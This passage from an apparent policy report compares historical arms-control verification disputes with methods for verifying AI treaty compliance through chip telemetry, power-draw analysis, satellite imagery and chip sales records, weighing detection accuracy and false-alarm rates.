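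The form of the disease was one way to tell the explanations apart, because eating infected meat causes anthrax in the gut, while breathing in spores causes anthrax in the lungs, a form that is rare in nature. But Soviet officials controlled the bodies and the records. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites reports that the KGB destroyed most of the hospital files. In 1988 a Soviet scientist, Pyotr Burgasov, brought autopsy records and photographs to the United States and persuaded many Western scientists that meat was to blame. The National Interest's *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979 (Thanks to a Secret Bioweapon)* notes that even those records contained signs of lung infection.

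Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been asking since 1979 for permission to investigate the Sverdlovsk leak, according to Brickley's *Matthew Meselson*. He got it in 1992, the same year that Boris Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, admitted what had happened. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the leak, as Dawn points out.

Meselson's team interviewed the victims' families and mapped where the victims had lived and worked. Their study, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), found that most had been in a narrow zone running from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Animals had died farther south along the same line, and the wind had blown from the north shortly before the outbreak. The dead livestock had seemed to support the Soviet story that bad meat was to blame, but bad meat was unlikely to cause deaths along the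 path of the wind. The team could have done much of this work in 1979 if the Soviet government had let them in.

The United States was right about the laboratory, but its motives are less clear. It made its suspicions public in March 1980, three months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and while members of the convention were meeting to review it. The timing suited Washington, but news of the outbreak had reached the West only a few months earlier, so an honest accuser might have spoken up at the same time.

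### Telling a true explanation from a false one

Iraq and the Soviet Union both responded to accusations by producing documents. American analysts discounted Iraq's documents, which were broadly truthful, while the Soviet autopsy records misled many of the scientists who saw them. A guilty state has as much reason as an innocent one to produce helpful documents, so documents that appear after an accusation are weak evidence unless someone can check them independently. Iraq's 1996 rocket declaration was better evidence because Iraq had made it five years before anyone asked about the tubes. Analysts could dismiss it only by supposing that Iraq had planned the deception in advance or had later chosen its centrifuge tubes to match an existing rocket.

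The accused state's control over the evidence also affected how long disputes lasted. Russia could not switch off seismometers in Finland, so outside scientists could correct the CIA within days. In the Sverdlovsk case, almost all the useful evidence was on Soviet territory, and the false story lasted 13 years. Krasnoyarsk does not fit this pattern, because the United States had good evidence almost from the start and the dispute still lasted about six years. The treaty's consultative commission could discuss the radar but could not rule on it, so the dispute ended only when Moscow decided it would gain more by confessing than by keeping the radar.

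If the American agencies had believed every innocent explanation, they would have been right about Iraq and the Kara Sea and wrong about Krasnoyarsk and Sverdlovsk. Rejecting every explanation would also have made them right twice and wrong twice. They would have done better to work out what else should be true if an explanation were correct, and then check it. For Iraq in September 2002, that meant obtaining the specifications of an Italian rocket.

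## Can monitors tell AI training from inference?

In a dispute over an AI treaty, the accused state will often say that its chips were only doing inference. A monitor may be able to check this, because training makes chips do things that inference does not. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls this workload classification, which means distinguishing AI development from AI use by high-level measurements such as power draw. In two recent experiments, software classified workloads correctly about 97 or 98 per cent of the time. Even so, it would flag a fair number of innocent data centres, and might flag some of them repeatedly. No instrument could classify some jobs, because governments have not agreed whether they count as training.

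### What the chips do

Training and inference both start with a forward pass. Software splits text into short pieces called tokens, and the chips multiply numbers representing these tokens by the model's weights to predict the next token. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) uses the standard estimate that this takes about two FLOP per weight for each token, or 64 billion FLOP per token for a model with 32 billion weights.

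Inference consists entirely of forward passes, but it loads a chip in two ways. When the model processes a prompt (prefill), the chip handles many tokens at once, and its calculating speed limits how fast it can work. The model then generates its answer one token at a time (decoding). The chip has to fetch the weights from memory at every step, so memory speed becomes the limit and much of the chip's calculating power goes unused.

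In training, a backward pass follows the forward pass. The program compares the model's prediction with the right answer, then works back through the model to calculate gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would have altered the error. The backward pass takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass, so training on a token takes about three times as many FLOP as reading it. The extra calculation uses more energy, but a monitor that measures only energy cannot tell a chip that trained on one million tokens from a chip that read three million.

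Next, the program uses the gradients to adjust the weights. This update involves little arithmetic but moves a lot of data to and from memory, so the chip's current drops briefly, then rises when the next forward pass begins. The drop recurs at every training step, and inference has no equivalent.

When many chips train one model together, each usually works on different examples, and the chips must combine their gradients before they update the weights. This exchange is visible in network traffic. There is one gradient for every weight, so a model with 32 billion weights produces about 64 gigabytes of gradients per step if each takes two bytes. A chatbot's users send and receive only text, at a few bytes per token. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest that inspectors could let 128 chips exchange data freely among themselves but restrict their connection to the outside, leaving enough bandwidth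 for text but far too little for gradients. The chips could then serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. They thought this more promising than classifying work by its power use, which they expected to be difficult if a government was trying to cheat.

### Readings from the chip itself

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether a chip's built-in instruments are enough to tell training from inference. Nvidia chips can report nine readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory in use and how busy the processor is. None of them reveals the model or its data. Rahman and Tajdari collected these readings on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop part to the B200 data-centre chip, during 867 runs of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.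 The runs covered 93 training jobs and 40 inference jobs. The paper's text counts 19 non-AI jobs, but its table lists 16.

Rahman and Tajdari then fitted a random forest, a program that pools the votes of hundreds of decision trees, to statistics from 30-second windows of these readings. On new runs, the program correctly labelled 98.2 per cent of windows as training or not training. That figure covers almost the whole collection, in which the researchers had disguised nearly half of the training runs. On undisguised work, the program made no mistakes with new runs of familiar jobs. With kinds of job that were missing from the data used to fit it, its accuracy averaged 97.6 per cent. This last figure is more relevant to a treaty, because real data centres will run plenty of software that the inspectors have never tested.

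The program needed to see how the readings changed over time. Rahman and Tajdari also tried a cruder test, which looked only at how much calculation a job does for each byte it moves from memory. They ran 286 configurations of non-training work on one type of chip, and 101 of them, or 35 per cent, fell in the same range as training. Prompt reading matched training almost exactly. They chose the configurations as difficult cases, so the 35 per cent is not an estimate for ordinary inference. But the overlap means an inspector could conclude little from a snapshot of a busy chip.

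The experiment was also much smaller than a real data centre. Each run used at most eight chips on one machine, and none tested a service answering many users at once, which is what an innocent operator would usually claim to be running. The readings are useful only if the operator cannot alter them, and guaranteeing that would require secure hardware.

### Current at the power cable

An inspector who does not trust the chip's own readings could attach a sensor to its power cable instead. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and took about ten million measurements a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, of which 510 were of training, 170 of inference and 250 of non-AI work. The AI recordings came from 17 families of openly available language models with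 4 billion to 21 billion weights.

Their detector, also a random forest, sorted recordings into the three classes with 97 per cent accuracy, on model families that were not in its training data. It relied on the rhythm of the current, not its absolute size. The weight update was the easiest part of training to recognise. Nearly all the useful signal lay below 20,000 cycles per second, and the detector was still about 95 per cent accurate when the researchers cut the sampling rate to 1/256 of the original, so a cheaper sensor might be enough.

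In both experiments, deliberately disguising the workload lowered the detection rate, in the worst cases to below half. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one physical chip, so they do not know whether the detector would work on another. Someone would also have to install and guard the probes, which means putting inspectors or their equipment inside a rival's data centre. Neither team tried the harder task of measuring a whole facility's power use from outside.

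### From accuracy to false alarms

The false-alarm rate of Gargiulo and Kulp's detector, meaning the share of inference it mistakes for training, cannot be calculated from its 97 per cent accuracy alone. The detector mislabelled roughly 32 of the 930 recordings, but Gargiulo and Kulp do not report how many of those were inference. The rate would be 19 per cent if all 32 were among the 170 recordings of inference, and zero if all 32 were recordings of training. Gargiulo and Kulp do report that an extra rule, added to catch disguised training, raised the rate by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the version of the detector.

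Rahman and Tajdari's program wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the windows without training and correctly flagged 98.90 per cent of those with it. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 32, which makes a flag much stronger evidence of training than seeing a large data centre run at full load. If an analyst first thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a chip is training, a flag raises this to about 40 per cent. But training is usually legal, so under the reference treaty the accuser would still have to show that the run was above the threshold and that nobody had declared it.

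If inspectors checked one 30-second window at each of 1,000 innocent facilities, they would wrongly flag about 31 of them at Rahman and Tajdari's rate. Monitoring one chip at an innocent facility for a day would cover 2,880 windows and produce about 88 false flags. A treaty could hardly treat each flag as an accusation, so inspectors would presumably look for repeated flags. Whether repetition helps depends on whether the mistakes are independent.

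| Rule for flagging a site | Innocent sites flagged per 1,000, if errors are independent | Innocent sites flagged per 1,000, if each site's workload fixes the result |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 31 | 31 |
| At least one flag in 10 checks | 267 | 31 |
| At least one flag in 100 checks | 955 | 31 |
| At least three flags in 5 checks | 0.3 | 31 |

If the errors were independent, like rolls of a die, a rule that required three flags out of five would remove almost all false alarms. At the other extreme, the detector would make the same mistake every time it saw a certain kind of innocent work, so the same 31 sites would fail every check and the other 969 would always pass. A year of daily flags at one of the 31 would look like overwhelming evidence, but it would be no stronger than the first flag.

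Real errors are probably closer to this second extreme. A data centre tends to run the same models on the same software for months, so if its work looks like training on Monday, it will probably look like training on Tuesday. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built two detectors using Gargiulo and Kulp's method. One learned only from honest recordings, and the other also learned from recordings of disguised training. When both were tested on the same recordings of a model reading prompts, with no training involved, the first labelled 2.4 per cent of the windows as training and the second labelled 100 per cent. Neither made any mistakes about a model writing answers. With the second detector, a company that used AI mainly to read long documents might therefore fail every inspection, while a company whose chatbot wrote long replies might pass every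 time.

These results come from one chip running one small model, and Kimpson's version of the method was less accurate on the original recordings than the published one (91 per cent against 97). The exact percentages may not apply to a large data centre. But the results suggest that a false-alarm rate is specific to the detector and the kind of work it monitors, and that a treaty body should not quote one number for all sites.

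Kimpson also ran a detector continuously, on the same chip it had learned from, and required three flags in five overlapping windows before it raised an alarm. It still raised three false alarms in 28 minutes of inference, or about six an hour, though the test was so short that the true rate could be much higher or lower. It raised none in more than eight hours on an idle chip.

An alternative is to record what the operator's permitted work looks like and flag anything different. Kimpson's version raised no alarms during the same 28 minutes and only one during the hours of idling, and it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of training windows. But an honest operator may leave something out of the recordings. When Kimpson left out idle chips, the detector was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time that the chip sat idle. An alarm from this kind of detector shows only that the chip did something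 the operator had not listed. It does not show that a model learned anything, because the detector also flagged a run that performed every step of training but discarded all the weight updates.

Inspectors can catch more secret training if they accept more false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator might make that trade by setting their program to flag workloads more readily, while a cloud company would not want to bother legitimate customers. Where to set the balance is a political choice, as the number of inspections was in the test-ban talks.

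### When generating text is part of training

So far, training and inference have been separate jobs, but reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason, combines them. The program gives the model a batch of problems, and the model writes several attempts at each one, which is ordinary inference except for its purpose. A checker or another model scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. The updated model then starts on the next batch.

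This writing step can take up most of the job. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which writing took about 70 per cent, 85 per cent and over 90 per cent of the time in each round. In the paper's own tests it took 49 per cent, or 58 per cent when the model produced longer chains of reasoning. The software that does the writing is the same kind that companies use to serve customers. Memory speed limits how fast it runs in both cases, according to *SortedRL* (2026).

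In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured power use while the Allen Institute for AI developed its Olmo 3 models. After the shared base training, the largest reasoning model went through a final stage of its own, in which generating text used 87 per cent of the energy. The chips generating text drew about 600 watts each, while those calculating the weight updates drew only 130 to 220 watts because they spent about three-quarters of the time waiting for text. An inspector looking for training would have found the busy chips doing work that Morrison and colleagues call "functionally identical" to large-scale inference, and the chips changing the model mostly idle.

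Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp list reinforcement learning among their training jobs, so we do not know how their detectors would label it. The detectors would probably classify the generating chips as doing inference, which is correct by the usual definition. Frequent weight transfers might reveal the training, because the generating chips need a new copy of the weights after each round. For a model with 32 billion weights, each copy is 64 gigabytes. *SortedRL* puts the generation step for a model of that size at 15 to 20 minutes. A chatbot company also installs new weights when it releases a new version, but it does not normally do so several times an hour.

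How much this matters depends on how large reinforcement learning becomes. For the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model, the final stage used about 97,000 chip-hours, compared with 1.1 million for the base model. Including failed runs and experiments, reinforcement learning accounted for 17 per cent of the project's computing, not counting the generation of training data in advance. Morrison and colleagues expect its share to grow.

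These are shares of time, energy and chip-hours, and they can differ a lot from shares of FLOP, the unit used in compute thresholds. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per weight, and training on it takes about six. If every token the model wrote were used once for training, generation would make up only a quarter of the total FLOP, however long it took. An inspector who estimated the run's size from the number of busy chips could therefore get a very different answer from one who had the laboratory's logs.

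### Other borderline jobs

Fine-tuning trains an existing model a little further, often for a specialised task. It changes the weights, so it is clearly training, and both detectors classified it as such. It is harder to decide how to count the computing used. A hospital might take a model already trained with 9.99 × 10^25 FLOP and spend another 2 × 10^23 adapting it to read medical notes. If the treaty counts each run separately, the hospital is hundreds of times below a threshold of 10^26. If the treaty counts all the computing that went into the model, the hospital's run puts the total slightly over the threshold.

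Synthetic-data production uses one model to write text that will later train another, and no weights change during the writing. For Olmo 3, this work took about 4.9 million chip-hours on Frontier, a government supercomputer separate from the machine used for training. Going by Morrison and colleagues' emissions estimates, it used slightly more energy than all of the final training runs combined. An inspector at Frontier would have seen only inference, because the work there involved no training.

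*Beyond Repeated Sampling* describes training a small model to suggest ideas that help a large model solve problems. To score eight sets of suggestions for one problem, the large model writes 1,024 answers and a judge assesses each one, before the small model's weights change. The large model is not trained, yet running it takes almost all of the computing. A treaty might count that computing towards the small model, or towards neither.

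Long reasoning can start as inference and later become part of training. An hour that a model spends on a customer's question is inference, but if the company saves the transcript and trains on it six months later, that hour of computing has also produced training data. Developers are interested in such material. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) investigates the text a model writes during reinforcement learning, which developers usually throw away, as a record of what the model learned. The reference treaty requires a state to declare a large run in advance, but a company cannot declare that it will train on the output if it only decides to do so later.

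### Two honest answers to one question

Suppose the treaty's threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a Chinese laboratory owns a model with a trillion weights. The model generates 40 trillion tokens of worked solutions to scientific problems, which takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP at two FLOP per weight per token. The laboratory then trains the model on the best tenth of the solutions, which takes another 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP at six FLOP per weight per token.

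China counts only the computing that changed the weights. Its total is 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter of the threshold, so it does not file a declaration. The United States also counts the computing that produced the training data, which brings the total to 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. Because that is over the threshold, the United States accuses China of hiding a training run.

Neither government is lying or has miscalculated. Beijing can point out that inference ordinarily means running a model without changing its weights. Washington can cite European Union guidelines that count synthetic-data generation and fine-tuning towards a model's training compute, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The two sides already agree on what the chips did, so better sensors would not help, and rerunning the whole job in front of neutral inspectors would only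 confirm both totals.

A disagreement like this could be sincere, but it would also suit a government looking for a pretext. Washington could accept the narrow reading for years while its own laboratories benefited from it, then adopt the broad one when it wanted to leave the treaty. The accusation would be hard to refute because it would rest on facts China had already admitted.

The parties could prevent this by specifying which computing counts, but both narrow and broad rules have drawbacks. A narrow rule would leave out most of the computing in the example above, and with it much of the work that improved the model. A broad rule would require companies to track which of their models' outputs later became training data, and would give inspectors a reason to ask about ordinary inference.

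## What can power use and satellite images show about a data centre?

Chip-level detectors need equipment inside a data centre, which a suspected state may not allow. Satellite images give good evidence of the building, so another state can usually establish from outside that a large computing site exists. The images give some evidence about whether the site holds AI chips, but almost none about whether those chips are carrying out a forbidden training run. A power meter at the site could help show what the chips are calculating, but researchers have so far tested this only on simulated data.

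*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five national technical means: remote sensing, energy monitoring, whistleblowers, customs data and financial intelligence. Their main strength is that they don't require the consent of the state being monitored. Governments have decades of practice with them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what states report about their nuclear sites. However, Wasil and colleagues warn that energy data may reveal only large violations, and that a state could spread its chips over many small sites.

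### Finding a large site

The research group Epoch AI maintains a public database of AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on the roof or around the building, a row of backup generators beside it, and a substation connecting it to the grid. In China, substations are often indoors, but the cables leaving the building are visible.

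Analysts can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook another kind of cooler for cooling towers and got an implausible 1.5 gigawatts. It thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 per cent of the time.

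Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene about 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's Wisconsin site should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. These figures are capacities, so a site may use less power.

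No government could easily hide a building of that size, but a treaty would also have to cover much smaller ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites reliably find data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers, which look odd on such a small building. A one-megawatt site can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single open-source study, whose software found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. An intelligence agency might do better, but a site near this limit could still reach 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days.

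Those estimates also assume that nobody is hiding the site. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could build underground, pump the heat into a large body of water or put the data centre inside a power plant. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding even 100,000 H100-equivalents is possible, though difficult. A site that generates its own electricity would not appear in grid records, but pollution from its generators may reveal it. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) reports that a NASA satellite instrument detected pollution from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2, about 1.5 kilometres from the data centre. That instrument covers the United States but not China.

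### Working out what is inside

Images can also show whether a site is running. In *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which follows a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI judged that the first building was operating in June 2025, partly because coloured smears on the satellite image showed that some cooling fans were turning. In March 2026 there was water vapour above the first building's towers but none above a second building, which still had a crane over it. By May the second building's fans were turning too, and cars were parked outside. Heat is another clue. Scher and Thiergart note that a working data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature all day. SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, advertises in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that it can spot a site starting up days or weeks before any announcement.

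Power use and satellite images do not identify the chips in a data centre. Epoch AI inferred the chip models at Horinger from the owner, the dates and what Huawei had available. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can tell AI data centres from others. Cooling helps somewhat, since AI chips produce an unusual amount of heat for the space they occupy. Only two of Horinger's three zones have the cooling that Epoch AI expects of an AI site. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) describes software that looks for AI sites using features such as power capacity and cooling type, but its developers treated the results as candidates, not as proof.

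Estimates of computing capacity based on power use can be far off if they assume the wrong chips. Horinger has about 18 per cent of Colossus 2's power but, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, only 7 per cent of its computing capacity, because its Huawei chips do less calculation per watt. An American analyst who knew only Horinger's power and assumed its chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2 would overestimate its capacity by a factor of about 2.6.

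### Ninety days at 100 megawatts

Suppose a satellite analyst finds a site with 100 megawatts for its computing equipment and correctly guesses that it uses H100s. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, but an eight-chip server is rated at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment, which brings the total to about 1,450 watts per chip. The site could therefore hold about 70,000 chips.

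If the site trains one model in a 16-bit number format for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), at 40 per cent of the H100's peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, the total is

70,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

The run would pass 10^26 FLOP after about six weeks. Epoch AI believes that most leading developers now train in an 8-bit format, which doubles the peak speed and could double the total. If the analyst had overestimated the power by a factor of 1.4, the true 16-bit total would be about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Any of these totals would exceed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

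But the site could draw the same power for the same 90 days while answering customers' questions, and the satellite images would look the same. It could also train three unrelated models with 7 × 10^25 FLOP each, none of which would need to be declared if the treaty counted each run separately. The calculation shows only what the site could have done, so an accuser who published it as the size of a secret training run would be misrepresenting it.

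Even an exact measure of the site's energy use would not establish how much computation it did. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an analyst could convert energy into a reasonable estimate of total FLOP. But Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that a power reading alone puts only a weak limit on that total if the operator is trying to hide work.

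### How the load changes over time

Changes in power use are more informative than the total. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that large training runs stay near full power for days or months, while the power used for inference rises and falls with user demand over the day and week. Over a few seconds, though, training can be less steady than inference. Thousands of chips may pause together to exchange gradients or save a copy of the model, and the site's power can drop to 20 or 25 per cent of its maximum before recovering. Inference produces irregular bursts because requests arrive at different times and need different amounts of work.

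A flat power load over 24 hours is weak evidence of training. A company can save up non-urgent inference requests, such as summarising a million documents, and process them through the night. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) expect this kind of inference to run chips close to their maximum power.

Vercellino and colleagues recorded the power use of up to 64 H100 chips ten times a second. When they fine-tuned a language model, power swung as the chips alternated between calculating and exchanging data, and the swings grew in proportion to the number of servers. When they trained an image generator on 16 servers, power ranged from about 12 to 48 kilowatts. The swings were especially large when the program paused training and ran inference, generating images to test the model. A monitor looking only for large swings would therefore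 have reacted more strongly to inference than to training.

### The once-a-second cycle

Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that looks for a regular rhythm in a data centre's power use. In the paper's model, a training step takes about a second. The chips spend 55 to 80 per cent of that time calculating, and power drops by roughly 30 per cent while they exchange gradients. The rhythm drifts because every step has to wait for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or the network is congested.

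The detector divides a five-minute power recording into 36 overlapping slices of 16 seconds. In each slice it measures the strength of 23 rhythms, from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second, and scores each by the logarithm of its strength relative to the median. It then chooses one rhythm per slice to get the highest total score, deducting a point for every step up or down in frequency between slices, and divides that total by the number of slices. Training scores higher than inference because it has a strong rhythm that the detector can follow even if the frequency drifts, whereas no single rhythm stays strong for long during inference.

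Kimpson and colleagues tested this on a simulated site where one main job, either training or inference, took 90 per cent of the computing power and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. A simulated meter outside the operator's control measured the total power 20 times a second, with a little random error added. They set the alarm to go off in 1 per cent of recordings in which the main job was inference. It then detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that operators were not trying to hide, even when the rhythm drifted a lot. A simpler test that looked for a fixed rhythm detected 98 per cent of perfectly steady runs but only 23 per cent of runs with moderate drift.

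The meter can be simple, since two readings a second were enough if each averaged the power over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32 per cent, so hourly electricity records would be useless for this. The meter would have to be at the building or its racks, which requires the host's consent. A utility may sometimes detect an oscillation from farther away. Mughees and colleagues describe an American utility that traced one of about 14.7 cycles per second to a single data-centre campus. To get such data, a foreign government would need the utility's cooperation or a spy inside it.

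The researchers also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only varying the amount of work in each training step worked well, hiding training in 73 per cent of five-minute recordings. A full day of recordings still exposed 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In a small real training run, this disguise required 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result. Kimpson and colleagues did not test large batteries, which could smooth out the rhythm without slowing the training. Inspectors could respond by putting a meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself.

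All of these detection rates come from synthetic recordings. The model of training uses published measurements, but the researchers devised the model of inference themselves and did not check it against a real data centre. On the one real chip they measured, the training rhythm changed the power by only a few watts out of about 370. They expect a much stronger signal when thousands of chips pause together, and the growing power swings that Vercellino and colleagues measured give this some support. But the rhythm may not always fall within the detector's range. Mughees and colleagues describe communication cycles of 20 to 40 per second, which is far above it.

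### Innocent sites that look the same

An innocent site that sets off one false alarm in every 100 five-minute recordings would set off about three a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined each day's recordings into a single test, which raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days at innocent sites. That result holds only if real innocent sites resemble the simulated one, and several common activities might make them differ.

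| Innocent activity | Why it looks suspicious | What would help to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial inference | Same chips and power; batches can run all night | Load that follows users' days and weeks; matching customer traffic and bills |
| Scientific computing | Long periods of high power; repeated calculations can imitate the training cycle | Job logs, grants of computing time, results that others can reproduce |
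| Cryptocurrency mining | Large, steady load day and night | Machines that can only mine; matching payments on a public blockchain |
| Equipment testing | Chips at full power before the site has any customers | Dated installation and test records; an end within days |

Cryptocurrency mining sites can be mistaken for AI data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts and up to 500 megawatts at a single site. An inspector could usually tell the difference in one visit, because most bitcoin mining machines cannot train a model. A company that mined on ordinary AI chips would find it harder to show that it was not training one.

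Testing can draw more power than training. Vercellino and colleagues' stress test pushed H100s to an average peak of 696 watts, almost their 700-watt limit. But the test's duration alone may be enough to clear the operator. Even at its full theoretical speed in the 8-bit format, the 100-megawatt site could perform only about 8 × 10^25 FLOP in a week, so a week-long test could not have concealed a run above 10^26 FLOP. Satellites might be able to confirm the duration by showing when the cooling started and stopped.

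Inference is the hardest workload for an outside observer to distinguish from training, because its power use can also follow a regular pattern. Kimpson and colleagues simulated inference requests that arrived in regular waves, a non-AI program that repeated the same calculation, and a power controller that switched up and down. They gave the resulting recordings to three classifiers that used a wider range of clues than the original detector. Every classifier labelled at least 97 per cent of the recordings of each kind as training.

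Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a site is secretly training a model, and the day-long test raises an alarm. If the test catches 87 per cent of secret runs and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent sites, the chance rises to about 95 per cent. But if one innocent site in 20 has a rhythmic load that always sets off the alarm, the chance rises to only about 26 per cent. Nobody has measured how common such loads are in real data centres, so it is not yet known which figure is closer to the truth.

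The detector developed by Kimpson and colleagues could also flag permitted training. They acknowledge that it would pick up fine-tuning and small training runs, and that it cannot measure how large a run is.

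## What can chip sales and shipping records show?

A monitor could count the chips that companies sold and check where they are now, instead of watching data centres. Sales and shipping records can reveal that chips are missing from where their buyer was supposed to keep them, but they rarely show where the chips went, and they don't show whether anyone used them for training.

### From the factory to the user

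Nvidia designs its chips but pays other companies to make them. A foundry produces the silicon, a packaging company joins it to memory, and a server maker typically installs eight chips in each server. The server may pass through a distributor before it reaches a cloud company, which rents computing to users.

| Company | Record it keeps | What the record omits |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry and packaging company | Number of chips made to each design | Who will buy them |
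| Nvidia | Invoice to its direct customer | Most later buyers |
| Server maker | Serial numbers, invoice, delivery address | Whether the server stays at that address |
| Freight company | Customs papers with declared contents and destination | False descriptions, any later journey |
| Distributor | Invoice to the next buyer | Who controls that buyer |
| Cloud company | Equipment list, customer contracts | What the customers compute |
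| User | Logs of the jobs it ran | Any job it chose not to log |

Only the end user's logs directly record training or inference, and the end user has the most reason to hide a violation.

Nvidia knows much less about its chips after the first sale. In its report for the quarter to April 2026, it attributed 54 per cent of its revenue to three direct customers, a category that includes server makers, distributors and some cloud companies. It can only estimate how much it earns from the indirect customers who buy through direct customers. It also believes that one AI company contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by renting cloud services from Nvidia's customers, which doesn't require buying any chips.

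Some sales and shipping records are false. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes Chinese sellers who bought chips through foreign shell companies and labelled shipments as tea or toys. CNAS wanted the US government to require a notice whenever a controlled chip crosses a border or changes owner. These notices would fill several of the gaps in the table.

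An investigator can learn more by comparing two records than by reading either alone. If a cloud company imported 10,000 chips and its data centres hold 7,000, somebody should be able to explain the other 3,000. They might be in a warehouse, on a ship, back at the factory for repair or with a lawful buyer, or they might be in China. Reporters used this method on Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and found a gap of about 50,000 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). An investigator who finds a gap still has to find the chips.

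### Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue

In the three months to 27 October 2024, Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for $7.7 billion. That was 22 per cent of its revenue, up from 15 per cent a year earlier, according to Nvidia's *Segment Information* for the quarter. Singapore had overtaken China, which American law barred from buying Nvidia's best chips.

Singapore's bill was large for such a small country, which attracted suspicion, and the suspicion grew after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled some American ones. Gao and Heijmans (2025) report in *Singapore buys only small amount of Nvidia chips, official says* that American officials were investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through third parties in Singapore. Nvidia indicated that it did not think DeepSeek had broken the export rules.

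Tan See Leng, a Singaporean trade minister, told parliament in February 2025 that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the same quarter. Most of those products went to large companies and the government. Tan said global companies often centralise billing in a regional hub and have the goods shipped elsewhere. Nvidia had already disclosed this in the filing that contained the 22 per cent figure, where it described shipments to Singapore as "insignificant".

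Suppose an American cloud company centralises its billing at a purchasing office in Singapore. The office pays for servers that a Taiwanese factory ships to Japan. Nvidia records the revenue under Singapore, though none of the chips go there.

Now suppose a smuggler sets up a company in Singapore. The company pays for servers that the factory sends to Malaysia, and a second company forwards them to China. Nvidia's table would look the same. Tan's figure can't distinguish the two cases either, because it covers only deliveries to Singapore and both shipments went elsewhere. The minister's explanation was probably true of most of the money, but it didn't show where the chips ended up. Later that month, Singapore charged three people with fraud in a case that news reports linked to Nvidia chips.

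Even a share below 1 per cent could matter to a treaty. One per cent of the quarter's revenue was $351 million, which would buy about 14,000 H100s at $25,000 each, the price implied by two cases on Epoch AI's list of smuggling allegations. That many chips could pass 10^26 FLOP in about seven months.

Nvidia has since switched to assigning revenue to the country where a customer has its headquarters, and its *Segment Information* for the year to January 2026 restates earlier years on that basis. Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region* preserves the main billing figures for the year to January 2025, so readers can compare the two methods on the same sales.

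| Country | Revenue by billing location ($ billion) | Revenue by customer's headquarters ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 |
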